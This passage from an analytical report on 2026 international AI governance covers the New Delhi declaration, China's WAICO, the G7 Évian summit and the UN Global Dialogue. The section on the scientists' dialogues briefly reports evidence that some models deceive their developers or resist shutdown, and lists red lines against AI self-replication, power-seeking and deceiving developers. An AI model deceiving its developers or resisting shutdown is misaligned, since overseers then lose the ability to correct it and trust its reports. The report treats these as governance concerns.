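| Environment | AI should be sustainable for the planet | AI systems should use energy efficiently |
| Equality and rights | Human rights and gender equality | Neither mentioned |
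| Market power | Avoid market concentration | Not mentioned |
| Safety | A short passage commending the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits | No mention of "safety" or "risk"; calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" |

The drafters had removed nearly everything in the Paris text that the Trump administration was likely to dislike. MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, noted that the remaining text matched the administration's positions fairly closely. The declaration supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation", and promises respect for national sovereignty.

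DGA Group reported that some provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure", but did not identify who applied it. Negotiators had already renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the Trusted AI Commons in the draft of 10 February, before the summit. The final text also omits "inclusivity", a theme of Modi's speech. Washington is the obvious suspect because it publicly objected to such language, but there is no direct evidence that it asked for these changes.

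Signing the declaration was mostly consistent with Kratsios's speech, because the text gave the UN no role and set no rules. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, used the term global governance to mean "bureaucracies and centralized control". He criticised the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance by name, accusing it of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He did not reject all regulation, and wanted existing American rules updated sector by sector. The signature was harder to reconcile with his advice that countries not join "purely symbolic" international efforts, a phrase that fairly describes the declaration.

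Kratsios spent most of the speech promoting American AI. Many governments in New Delhi wanted "AI sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology, and he told them that real sovereignty means "owning and using best-in-class technology", preferably American. He announced loans and other finance for countries that buy it, a branch of the Peace Corps to help them install it, and a scheme to include their own AI companies in American export packages. Refusing to sign India's declaration after making these offers at India's summit would have been awkward.

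China had to give up more than the United States did. Chen used his speech to promote Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative and a UN resolution on helping countries develop AI. The declaration mentions neither, although the UN's large role in the Paris text had been part of that text's appeal to Beijing. But it favours national sovereignty, open-source AI and wider access for developing countries, so China had little reason to refuse. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the result as a move away from a single Western standard. Both governments could therefore praise sovereignty in New Delhi, although the United States presented it as a reason to buy American and China disagreed.

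The safety agenda weakened most. Both countries agreed in 2023 that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but in New Delhi they agreed only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control came up often at side events but rarely in the leaders' public discussions, according to DGA Group. The executives were more forthcoming than the governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, Perrigo reported.

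Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw the American signature as proof that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and hoped governments would build on them with binding ones. Free Malaysia Today (2026) reported both reactions. Kak's assessment seems more accurate, because Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Israel and Iran, and a text acceptable to all four is unlikely to require much of anyone.

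### How many countries endorsed it

Reports give different numbers of signatories because countries kept joining after the summit. Free Malaysia Today reported that India had already delayed publication by a day to gather more signatures.

| Date | Countries | International organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2026 | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| 24 February 2026 | 89 | 2 | 91 |
| By 12 March 2026 | 90 | 2 | 92 |

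Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the first figure at the close of the summit. The two organisations are the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Colombia was the last to join.

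Some reports give 89, which matches the list in *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026). That list includes Bangladesh but not the three later countries. An essay by Singh and colleagues gives 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

The total is well above the 58 countries that endorsed the Paris statement. Of the six countries that signed at Bletchley Park but not in Paris, only Turkey is missing from the New Delhi list.

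### What the companies promised

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary promises by AI companies. Companies will publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their AI systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They will also improve testing of their models in under-represented languages and cultures. The testing commitment mentions shared datasets and benchmarks but leaves each company "flexibility" over its tools and methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

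Singh and colleagues report that thirteen developers signed, including Amazon. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. None of these ten is Chinese. Singh and colleagues describe the group as "global and Indian" and do not mention a Chinese member, so the other three are very unlikely to include one.

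Outsiders can check the promise about usage data fairly easily by seeing whether a company publishes any. The promise was also easy to make, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both released usage studies in 2025. Developers of open-weight models have more trouble keeping it in full because they can't monitor downloaded copies. Most Chinese companies would face this problem, but Meta signed even though it has the same problem with its open models.

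Fortune (2026) described the two promises as "safety commitments", which overstates them. The promise on languages is relevant to safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer tested less. But neither promise deals with the dangers that companies had agreed to manage at Seoul. The New Delhi commitments include no risk thresholds and no conditions under which a company must hold back a model. They also did not replace the Seoul commitments, which the signatories are still supposed to keep.

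### The statement by the United States and India

The United States signed a second text in New Delhi that better reflects what Washington wanted. On 20 February, the day Kratsios spoke, the American and Indian governments issued a joint statement on a US-India AI Opportunity Partnership. They attached it to the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains that India joined at the summit.

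The US and India pledged to take an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", and rejected the "paralysis of fear". *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*, from IANS, reports that they also promised to bring their regulation closer together and strengthen supply chains for chips and energy. NDTV highlighted their warning that the greatest danger to democratic societies is not the rapid advance of AI but a failure to lead it.

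That sentence could not have appeared in the main declaration, which China had to be able to sign. The declaration does not address who should lead in AI, whereas the bilateral statement is largely about ensuring that democracies lead. India signed both within two days. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, thought the agreements helped renew the technology relationship after a turbulent 2025. The summit brought India a cautious improvement in relations with Beijing and a much more substantial deal with Washington.

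In June 2026 Helberg announced that 35 nations had signed a successor to the bilateral statement, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, South Asian Herald (2026) reported. The version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is milder than the bilateral statement. It refers to an approach that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation" but does not call that approach unapologetic. The United States was evidently willing to sign multilateral texts on AI when it had shaped the agenda.

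### The handover to Geneva

The summit series moves to Geneva in June 2027. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reported the plans that the Swiss cabinet set out in August 2026. One of its two priorities is the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. This brings back the word "safe", which the New Delhi drafters avoided, although "safe use" concerns the people who apply AI at least as much as the companies that build it.

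No one has publicly announced invitations to China or the United States, or whom either might send. Both took part in all four earlier summits, so the Swiss will presumably invite them. Geneva should be easier for China to attend than New Delhi was, because Switzerland has no border dispute with China and the summit falls four months after Chinese New Year. If China sends another vice-minister and no companies, the holiday will not be the reason.

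## Shanghai, 2025 and 2026: China's own conference and its new organisation

Chinese AI companies stayed away from the New Delhi summit, but they exhibit in large numbers every year at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Most of the leading American laboratories skipped WAIC in 2025. At that year's conference, in July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement a year later, the day before Xi Jinping opened the 2026 conference.

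### A trade fair with a government meeting attached

WAIC started in 2018 and is still largely a trade fair. In 2024 the organisers added a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, which gives foreign ministers and heads of government a reason to come. The foreign ministry is now one of five central government bodies that run the event with the city of Shanghai, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings briefing. For 2026 the organisers announced over 140 forums and more than 300 product launches.

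At the 2026 conference, crowds gathered around humanoid robots in the exhibition hall while officials and academics gave carefully worded speeches across the street. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the event in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a set of short commentaries from Stanford's DigiChina project. Sacks noted that Chinese companies interpret such speeches as policy guidance and may benefit from following it. A speech at WAIC therefore has a domestic audience as well as a foreign one, whereas the declarations from Paris and New Delhi had hardly any domestic audience.

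### Who attends

More than 800 companies, most of them Chinese, exhibited in 2025. Huawei publicly showed a computing system that links 384 of its own AI chips for the first time, and Zhipu released its GLM-4.5 model during the conference. In 2026, more than 1,100 companies exhibited, according to *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026), and Huawei displayed a newer system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD.

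The most important launch in 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DigiChina called the timing "seemingly coordinated" with the conference. It may have been, but Moonshot also had its own reason to launch that week, because the world's technology press was in Shanghai. Moonshot's stand was rather bare, and Sacks found staff there offering a chance to win free use of the model to anyone who followed the company on social media.

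Tesla, Google and Amazon took part in the 2025 exhibition, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, spoke. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told WIRED that the US government was absent and that xAI was the only major American AI laboratory to send staff.

The evidence on American attendance is more limited for 2026. Ng and Chan list the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, among those present, but they name no American official. The Americans known to have attended were mainly researchers and consultants.

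Neither the US government nor the laboratories seem to have explained their absence. The companies have an obvious commercial reason, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, whereas Tesla has a factory in Shanghai. A visit by a senior US official would have made the conference more prestigious while China was using it to promote an alternative to American leadership.

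Few Americans went, but the 2026 conference drew 432 foreign speakers and official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). The second figure mixes countries with organisations, so it isn't comparable with the 100 or so delegations in New Delhi. The Americans who did go heard a good deal about US trade policy. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that export controls and trade blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main Chinese complaint. As a gesture of goodwill, people most often asked for Chinese organisations to be removed from a blacklist.

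### Two plans in one week

Li made his proposal at the opening ceremony on 26 July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. He warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. Chinese officials offered Shanghai as the headquarters and called the organisation an "important international public good", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reported.

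The same day, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Its 13 points include computing infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards and training for developing countries. Three days earlier the White House had published *America's AI Action Plan*, which contains more than 90 actions for US government agencies.

| Subject | American plan, 23 July 2025 | Chinese plan, 26 July 2025 |
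|---|---|---|
| Aim | Win the AI race | Spread the benefits of AI through international cooperation |
| International bodies | Promote American values there and counter Chinese influence | Support the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance |
| Other countries | Export American chips, models and software to allies | Help developing countries with infrastructure and skills |
| Open models | Encourage them | Encourage them |
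| Dangerous abilities | Government tests of frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons | Risk assessments, tests, and shared information about threats |
| Who has to act | Named American agencies | Governments, companies and others in general |

The American plan has a passage on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. It criticises many of these bodies for proposing "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, and says Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It directs the State and Commerce departments to argue in these bodies for rules that favour innovation. China proposed its new organisation later that week. Beijing can't have worked out a 13-point plan and a new international body in three days, although the timing encouraged commentators to treat them as a reply to the American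 plan.

Contrary to the two governments' reputations, China's plan expresses more concern about risk than the American one. It calls for a widely accepted safety framework, with regulation tiered by level of danger. The American plan barely mentions "safety", but it assigns a specific agency, CAISI, to test frontier models for specific dangers. It was therefore easier to check in 2026 whether the American government had kept to its plan than whether China's had.

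Both governments also support open-weight models in their plans, partly because they are competing for the same customers. A country whose hospitals and ministries build their software on a free model tends to stay with that model's developer and its standards.

### What the scientists agreed

In the days before the 2025 conference, Chinese and Western scientists met in Shanghai for the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the unofficial talks that began in October 2023. Each meeting has ended with a joint statement that builds on the previous one.

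At the first meeting, at Ditchley Park in England, participants asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governments to register the most powerful models. In Beijing in March 2024, participants drew up five red lines. They wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power by improper means, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about its abilities. In Venice that September, participants considered how governments could tell whether anyone had crossed such a line. They proposed emergency agreements between countries and a requirement that developers show their models are safe.

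The 2025 statement, the Shanghai consensus, responded to new evidence that some models deceive their developers or resist being shut down. It called on developers to give safety assurances, including outside evaluations, before releasing a model, and on governments to agree on verifiable red lines. Signatories included Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, who has won both a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize.

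These statements are far more specific than anything governments have signed. The Beijing red lines are close to the thresholds that ministers at Seoul hoped to develop by the Paris summit but later dropped. Yao and Xue Lan, who signed the Beijing list, are also leading figures in CnAISDA, which has itself called for red lines. The scientists' meetings could plausibly influence Chinese policy through them, although neither the Chinese nor the US government has adopted the list.

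Hinton also spoke at WAIC itself and supported an international consortium on AI safety, according to Outlook Business. He argued that no government wants an AI system to take control from people, so they share an interest in preventing it, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid nuclear war. Methods for making a model benign might also be separable from methods for making it more capable, which would let rivals share safety methods without giving away capabilities. The separation is the weak point, because a method that makes a model follow its developers' intentions more reliably also makes it a better product, and possibly a better weapon.

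During the 2025 conference, the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI held a day-long forum where Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell spoke. Its founder, Brian Tse, told WIRED that a visitor could have attended safety events for seven days straight, unlike at some other global AI summits.

By 2026 the smaller forums had moved on to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Sacks, writing for DigiChina, heard speakers discuss whether agents should have legal status, whether every humanoid robot should have an identity number from manufacture to disposal, and whether agents from different countries could work together. These are practical problems for a country that wants robots in its factories soon, and they only partly overlap with the scientists' concerns about loss of control.

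### Xi's speech in 2026

Xi attended WAIC in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. Most of his earlier remarks on AI came from closed Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries. At WAIC, he told an international audience that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country". Ng and Chan reported that he also objected to "overstretching" the idea of national security, a familiar Chinese complaint about American chip controls.

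The passages on risk were newer. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, wrote for DigiChina that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" as a risk of AI specifically. He had used the phrase in January, but about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Chinese leaders used to mention safety briefly near the end of a speech, but Xi gave it a prominent place in this one. Xi also called for new laws, systems to monitor risks, and an emergency response mechanism.

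Lu argued that the change came because Chinese officials could no longer treat the dangers of the most advanced models as distant once their own companies neared the frontier. She left open whether it was sincere or opportunistic. Arcesati was more cautious, because "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She did not think the speech showed that China's leaders worry about misaligned AI in the way safety researchers abroad do.

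What happens to open-weight models will be a better test of the phrase about loss of control. Xi reaffirmed China's support for these models, though some people had begun to doubt that it would last. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, gave two reasons: training is becoming so expensive that companies need paying customers, and releasing a more powerful model carries more risk. She expected Beijing to respond with more testing before release and stricter rules on what developers may publish. The phrase will have meant something if those rules come and cover dangerous abilities as well as political content.

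Xi offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years and said China would give 30 of them access to a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. The training offer is modest, at about 1,000 places a year, or fewer than ten for each developing country. China's planning agency also released an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and open ecosystems, according to Tanner and colleagues.

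### What the WAICO agreement says

No country had publicly said it would join WAICO until the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote international cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

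Any state may join WAICO. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards. The Council can set up working groups and admit other states and international organisations as observers. WAICO will have a founding treaty and permanent staff, which the AI summit series lacks.

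The organisation's tasks are mostly about spreading AI. SESEC lists three priorities: building skills and access in developing countries, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the United Nations. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, which coordinates communications policy among former Soviet states, adds the task of harmonising technical standards. According to a summary of the draft by Kazakhstan's government, which the Russian site Mail.ru published, the agreement covers only civilian uses.

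None of these accounts mentions a power to inspect a company, restrict a model or penalise a member. Nor do they explain who will pay, how the Council will vote, or how many countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Some of this may be undecided, because SESEC reported in August that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. The voting rule matters most, because one vote per member would give Lesotho as much formal say as China, while consensus would let China block any decision.

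China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and would push for WAICO to start operating as a real institution, the business news outlet Yicai reported (第一财经, 2026).

### Who signed, and who did not

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, which brought the total to 37 on SESEC's list.

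| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| East and South-East Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar | Brunei, Vietnam |
| Russia and Central Asia | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | None |
| South and West Asia | Oman, Pakistan | Iran |
| North, West and Central Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal | Sudan, Togo |
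| East and southern Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, South Africa, Zambia | Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The new organisation had 38 members by mid-August, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. In November the Chinese foreign ministry still put the number of founding members at 38, so the early rush to join seems to have ended, unless members that joined later don't count as founders.

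Supporters present WAICO as an opening for countries that had no place in Western-led groups. At the conference, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries" and that every nation needs a seat at the table, as KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* reported. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thought that officials in Washington would dismiss Beijing's language about diversity and sovereignty, but that they were not the intended audience. Most governments have no frontier laboratory and worry about being shut out of the AI economy.

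The list of members largely supports this. Of the 37 countries in the table, only China, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. None belongs to the G7, the European Union or the OECD. The OECD's AI principles underlie the Global Partnership on AI, which SESEC treats as WAICO's nearest Western counterpart. Some members already took part in other international AI efforts. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had joined the Global Partnership, and even Russia and Iran endorsed the New Delhi declaration. But voting in a permanent council would give members a larger role than endorsing a finished text every year or so, if they do get votes that count.

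Senior officials provided several of WAICO's first 29 signatures. The opposing view, that WAICO is mostly for show and has few senior signatories and no Western ones, is therefore wrong, or at least exaggerated, about seniority. China's foreign minister signed for Beijing. The deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan signed too, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, as did a deputy head of the Russian president's office and Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs. South Africa sent its science minister, BRICS Africa Channel reported. Kazakhstan's president was in Shanghai the next day and said WAICO could become a leading institution on AI. By comparison, China had sent only a vice-minister to the Bletchley Park and New Delhi summits.

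It fits the second group better. 央视新闻 (2026), the news service of the state broadcaster CCTV, named the eight people who signed at the end of July. Two were ministers, from Brunei and Togo, five were ambassadors, and Vietnam's signatory was the diplomat temporarily in charge of its embassy. An ambassador's signature has the same legal force as a minister's, but it suggests that these governments did not think the occasion important enough to send a minister to China.

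The point about Western countries is correct, but the other absences seem more informative, because Beijing could never have expected Germany or Canada to join. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which belong with China to the BRICS group of large developing economies, are not in the table, and neither are Nigeria, Mexico and Singapore. Thailand is also missing, although its leader attended the conference. CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) described the first signatories as countries in the Global South, which is a loose description of a group that includes Russia, Belarus and Serbia.

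A Chinese research centre estimated that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's land and people, and SESEC repeats the figure. By ordinary population statistics, they have closer to two-fifths of the world's people, more than a third of whom live in China. Schaefer noted that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology had not been very successful. She thought this offer was more attractive than most, but wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before concluding it had real support.

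Even if many more countries join, it isn't clear how much influence they will have. China is the only member with frontier developers, so WAICO's technical standards will probably start from Chinese practice, and when it matches buyers with suppliers, it will mostly bring customers to Chinese companies. Schaefer called it a way of steering developing countries towards Chinese technology. The United States was doing something similar with the export packages that Michael Kratsios promoted in New Delhi, and a poor country might reasonably consider both offers and compare prices.

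That may become harder. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng and Chan that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, the US-led alliance on supply chains. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on 25–26 June 2026, three weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement. In August, The Next Web reported that Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both camps.

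## Évian and Geneva, 2026: the G7 and the United Nations dialogue

At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in the summer of 2026, the leaders of seven rich democracies had lunch with the heads of the biggest Western AI companies. China was absent. Less than three weeks later, the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva and invited all 193 member states, including China.

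| | G7 summit, Évian | UN Global Dialogue, Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15–17 June 2026 | 6–7 July 2026 |
| Governments | Seven members and five guests | 163 delegations |
| United States | President Donald Trump | A senior adviser from the White House science office |
| China | Absent | The minister of industry and information technology |
| Companies | About a dozen executives at the leaders' lunch | Some of the 1,000 or more organisations present |
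| Result on AI | A declaration on child safety, and nothing binding on frontier AI | A summary by the two chairs |

### The lunch at Évian

Emmanuel Macron, the host of the G7 summit, invited the leaders of India, South Korea, Brazil, Kenya and Egypt as guests. France had also tried to invite China, according to diplomatic sources cited in The Star's *G7 leaders' June summit to include India, South Korea, Brazil, Kenya* (2026). French officials said that China would not attend and still objected to the G7 as a "club of rich countries". It isn't clear whether France sent a formal invitation or whether China refused one. One official said the guests were all democracies and market economies, which is hard to reconcile with France having approached China. Macron did include China in a videoconference with G7 members, according to Modern Ghana's *Macron leads effort to bridge divides with Trump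 at France's G7 summit*.

The executives joined the leaders on the last day. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Alex Wang of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, and people from Salesforce, Cohere and several smaller companies, including one each from Italy, India and Japan. None of the companies is Chinese, and there is no sign that France invited a Chinese company. Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, and Axios' *New global order* (2026) concluded from the scene that AI companies had become the equivalent of nation-states.

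The lunch was private, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who spoke anonymously to CNBC. They said Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI, and that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed the United States could lead one. Amodei wanted the countries to cooperate on access to frontier models, on the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and on chip trade that excludes China. Altman proposed something closer to an international institution, a forum that would set globally accepted testing standards and provide impartial risk analysis. OpenAI's summary of the idea does not exclude any country.

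The proposal for American leadership came at an odd time, because on 12 June the US government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, and the company had disabled both worldwide to comply. According to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), Macron used the summit to look for a way around the ban that would let "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models. For the Europeans, dependence on Washington had become a more immediate problem than competition from China.

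The lunch produced no binding commitments. The leaders adopted nine declarations at the summit, including one on protecting children online. That declaration covers both chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age and joint action against AI-generated sexual abuse material. But Tanner and colleagues noted that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's 2023 scheme under which developers report how they manage risks. Ministers had updated the scheme's reporting rules only a month earlier.

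Digital commitments were a smaller share of the total at Évian than the year before, but the G7 Research Group in Toronto thought the summit made up for this in substance, and pointed to the session with the chief executives. That assessment seems generous because, although the session was new, it isn't clear what any government or company did differently as a result.

### What the UN dialogue can do

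The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue in August 2025, along with a scientific panel to inform it. Its mandate, quoted in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to facilitate open discussion. The mandate doesn't allow the dialogue to negotiate a treaty, set a standard or instruct anyone. Unlike the Bletchley Park summit, the dialogue is also meant to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides between and within countries.

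Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session. They divided the agenda into four subjects:

- the opportunities and wider effects of AI
- the gap between countries that have AI and countries that don't
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including whether different countries' rules can work together
- human rights, transparency and human oversight

Six months of consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries get what they need to use or regulate AI, such as electricity, computing power, data and trained people.

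The ministers' speeches explain the governments' choice fairly well. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the second afternoon, Uganda's minister pointed out that Africa holds less than 1% of the world's computing power for AI. Malawi's minister described unreliable energy and unaffordable data, and said that countries like his had to accept unacceptable risks or be left behind. Indonesia's minister summed up her position as "capacity before compliance". These governments were saying that a country without engineers or a regulator can't do much about safety, not that safety was unimportant.

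So many delegations attended that there was little time to exchange views. Ministers read short statements one after another, and on the second day the chairs closed the governments' session and apologized to those who had not yet spoken.

The outcome was a summary by the chairs, which governments did not have to sign. It identifies four "areas of emerging convergence", as UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

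- AI holds promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks
- divides in computing power, data and skills need sustained investment
- human rights, and children in particular, need protection
- nobody can govern AI alone

Safe and secure AI was one of the four subjects on the agenda but is not one of the four areas of convergence. The result is much closer to what governments asked for in the consultations than to what everyone else asked for.

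### Who spoke for China and the United States

More than 60 ministers took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. One was Li Lecheng, China's minister of industry and information technology. He outranked the vice-ministers China had sent to Bletchley Park and New Delhi, but not the vice-premier it had sent to Paris.

Li told the meeting that China supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI, according to China Electronics News, a newspaper that his ministry oversees. He offered to help developing countries build AI technology and services, promoted open-source cooperation, and called for a broadly agreed framework and standards. He addressed AI's dangers only with the usual statement about balancing development and security.

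China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, said more pointedly that countries have the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). He didn't name the United States, but it had held a summit of its supply-chain alliance, Pax Silica, less than two weeks earlier.

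The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* (Richardson, 2026), she spoke about adoption and economic growth and asked governments to treat industry as a full partner, arguing that companies often understand AI development better than governments do. Her rank and message were consistent with American policy, and it is perhaps more surprising that the United States sent anyone. Michael Kratsios, who runs the office, had already rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the UN five months before his speech in New Delhi (Axios, 2025).

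The two countries disagreed about the UN, but both spoke mostly about spreading AI. In their few minutes of speaking time, neither discussed loss of control or biological weapons, the risks that had brought them to Bletchley Park.

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, was the most active Chinese body in Geneva that week. It held a seminar with China's UN mission on spreading the benefits of AI. At the AI for Good summit, a separate UN event that began as the dialogue was ending, it launched an initiative that invites organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing models. The initiative's value will depend on whether foreign testers join. In *China's vision for global AI governance*, Xiao (2026), vice-dean of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, also describes attending AI for Good and several closed-door discussions. It is unclear whether any Chinese AI company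 attended the dialogue, though one easily could have, since over 1,000 organisations were present.

### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Secretary-General António Guterres chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, and put the list to the General Assembly in February 2026.

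Such lists usually pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, WTOP (2026) reported. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member's links with a state-owned bank. China asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue".

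Despite the American government's opposition, two of the panel's 40 members come from the United States, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. They are Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado. China also has two, Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business.

Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, leads the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The panel covers more than the safety report does, including culture, children and the economy. The preliminary report they presented in Geneva describes the dangers of AI more bluntly than any government did there. It warns that AI might cause "catastrophic harm", either by itself or through people who misuse it, according to the United Nations' *AI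 Governance*. It also finds that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind.

The report argues that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Yet the chairs declined to recommend any action because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel and damage its role as a source of evidence. This was probably prudent, given that Washington had already accused the panel of overreach. But it means that the panel can warn governments not to wait, yet leaves the question of what they should do to a dialogue that has no power to make decisions.

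### A small club or a universal forum

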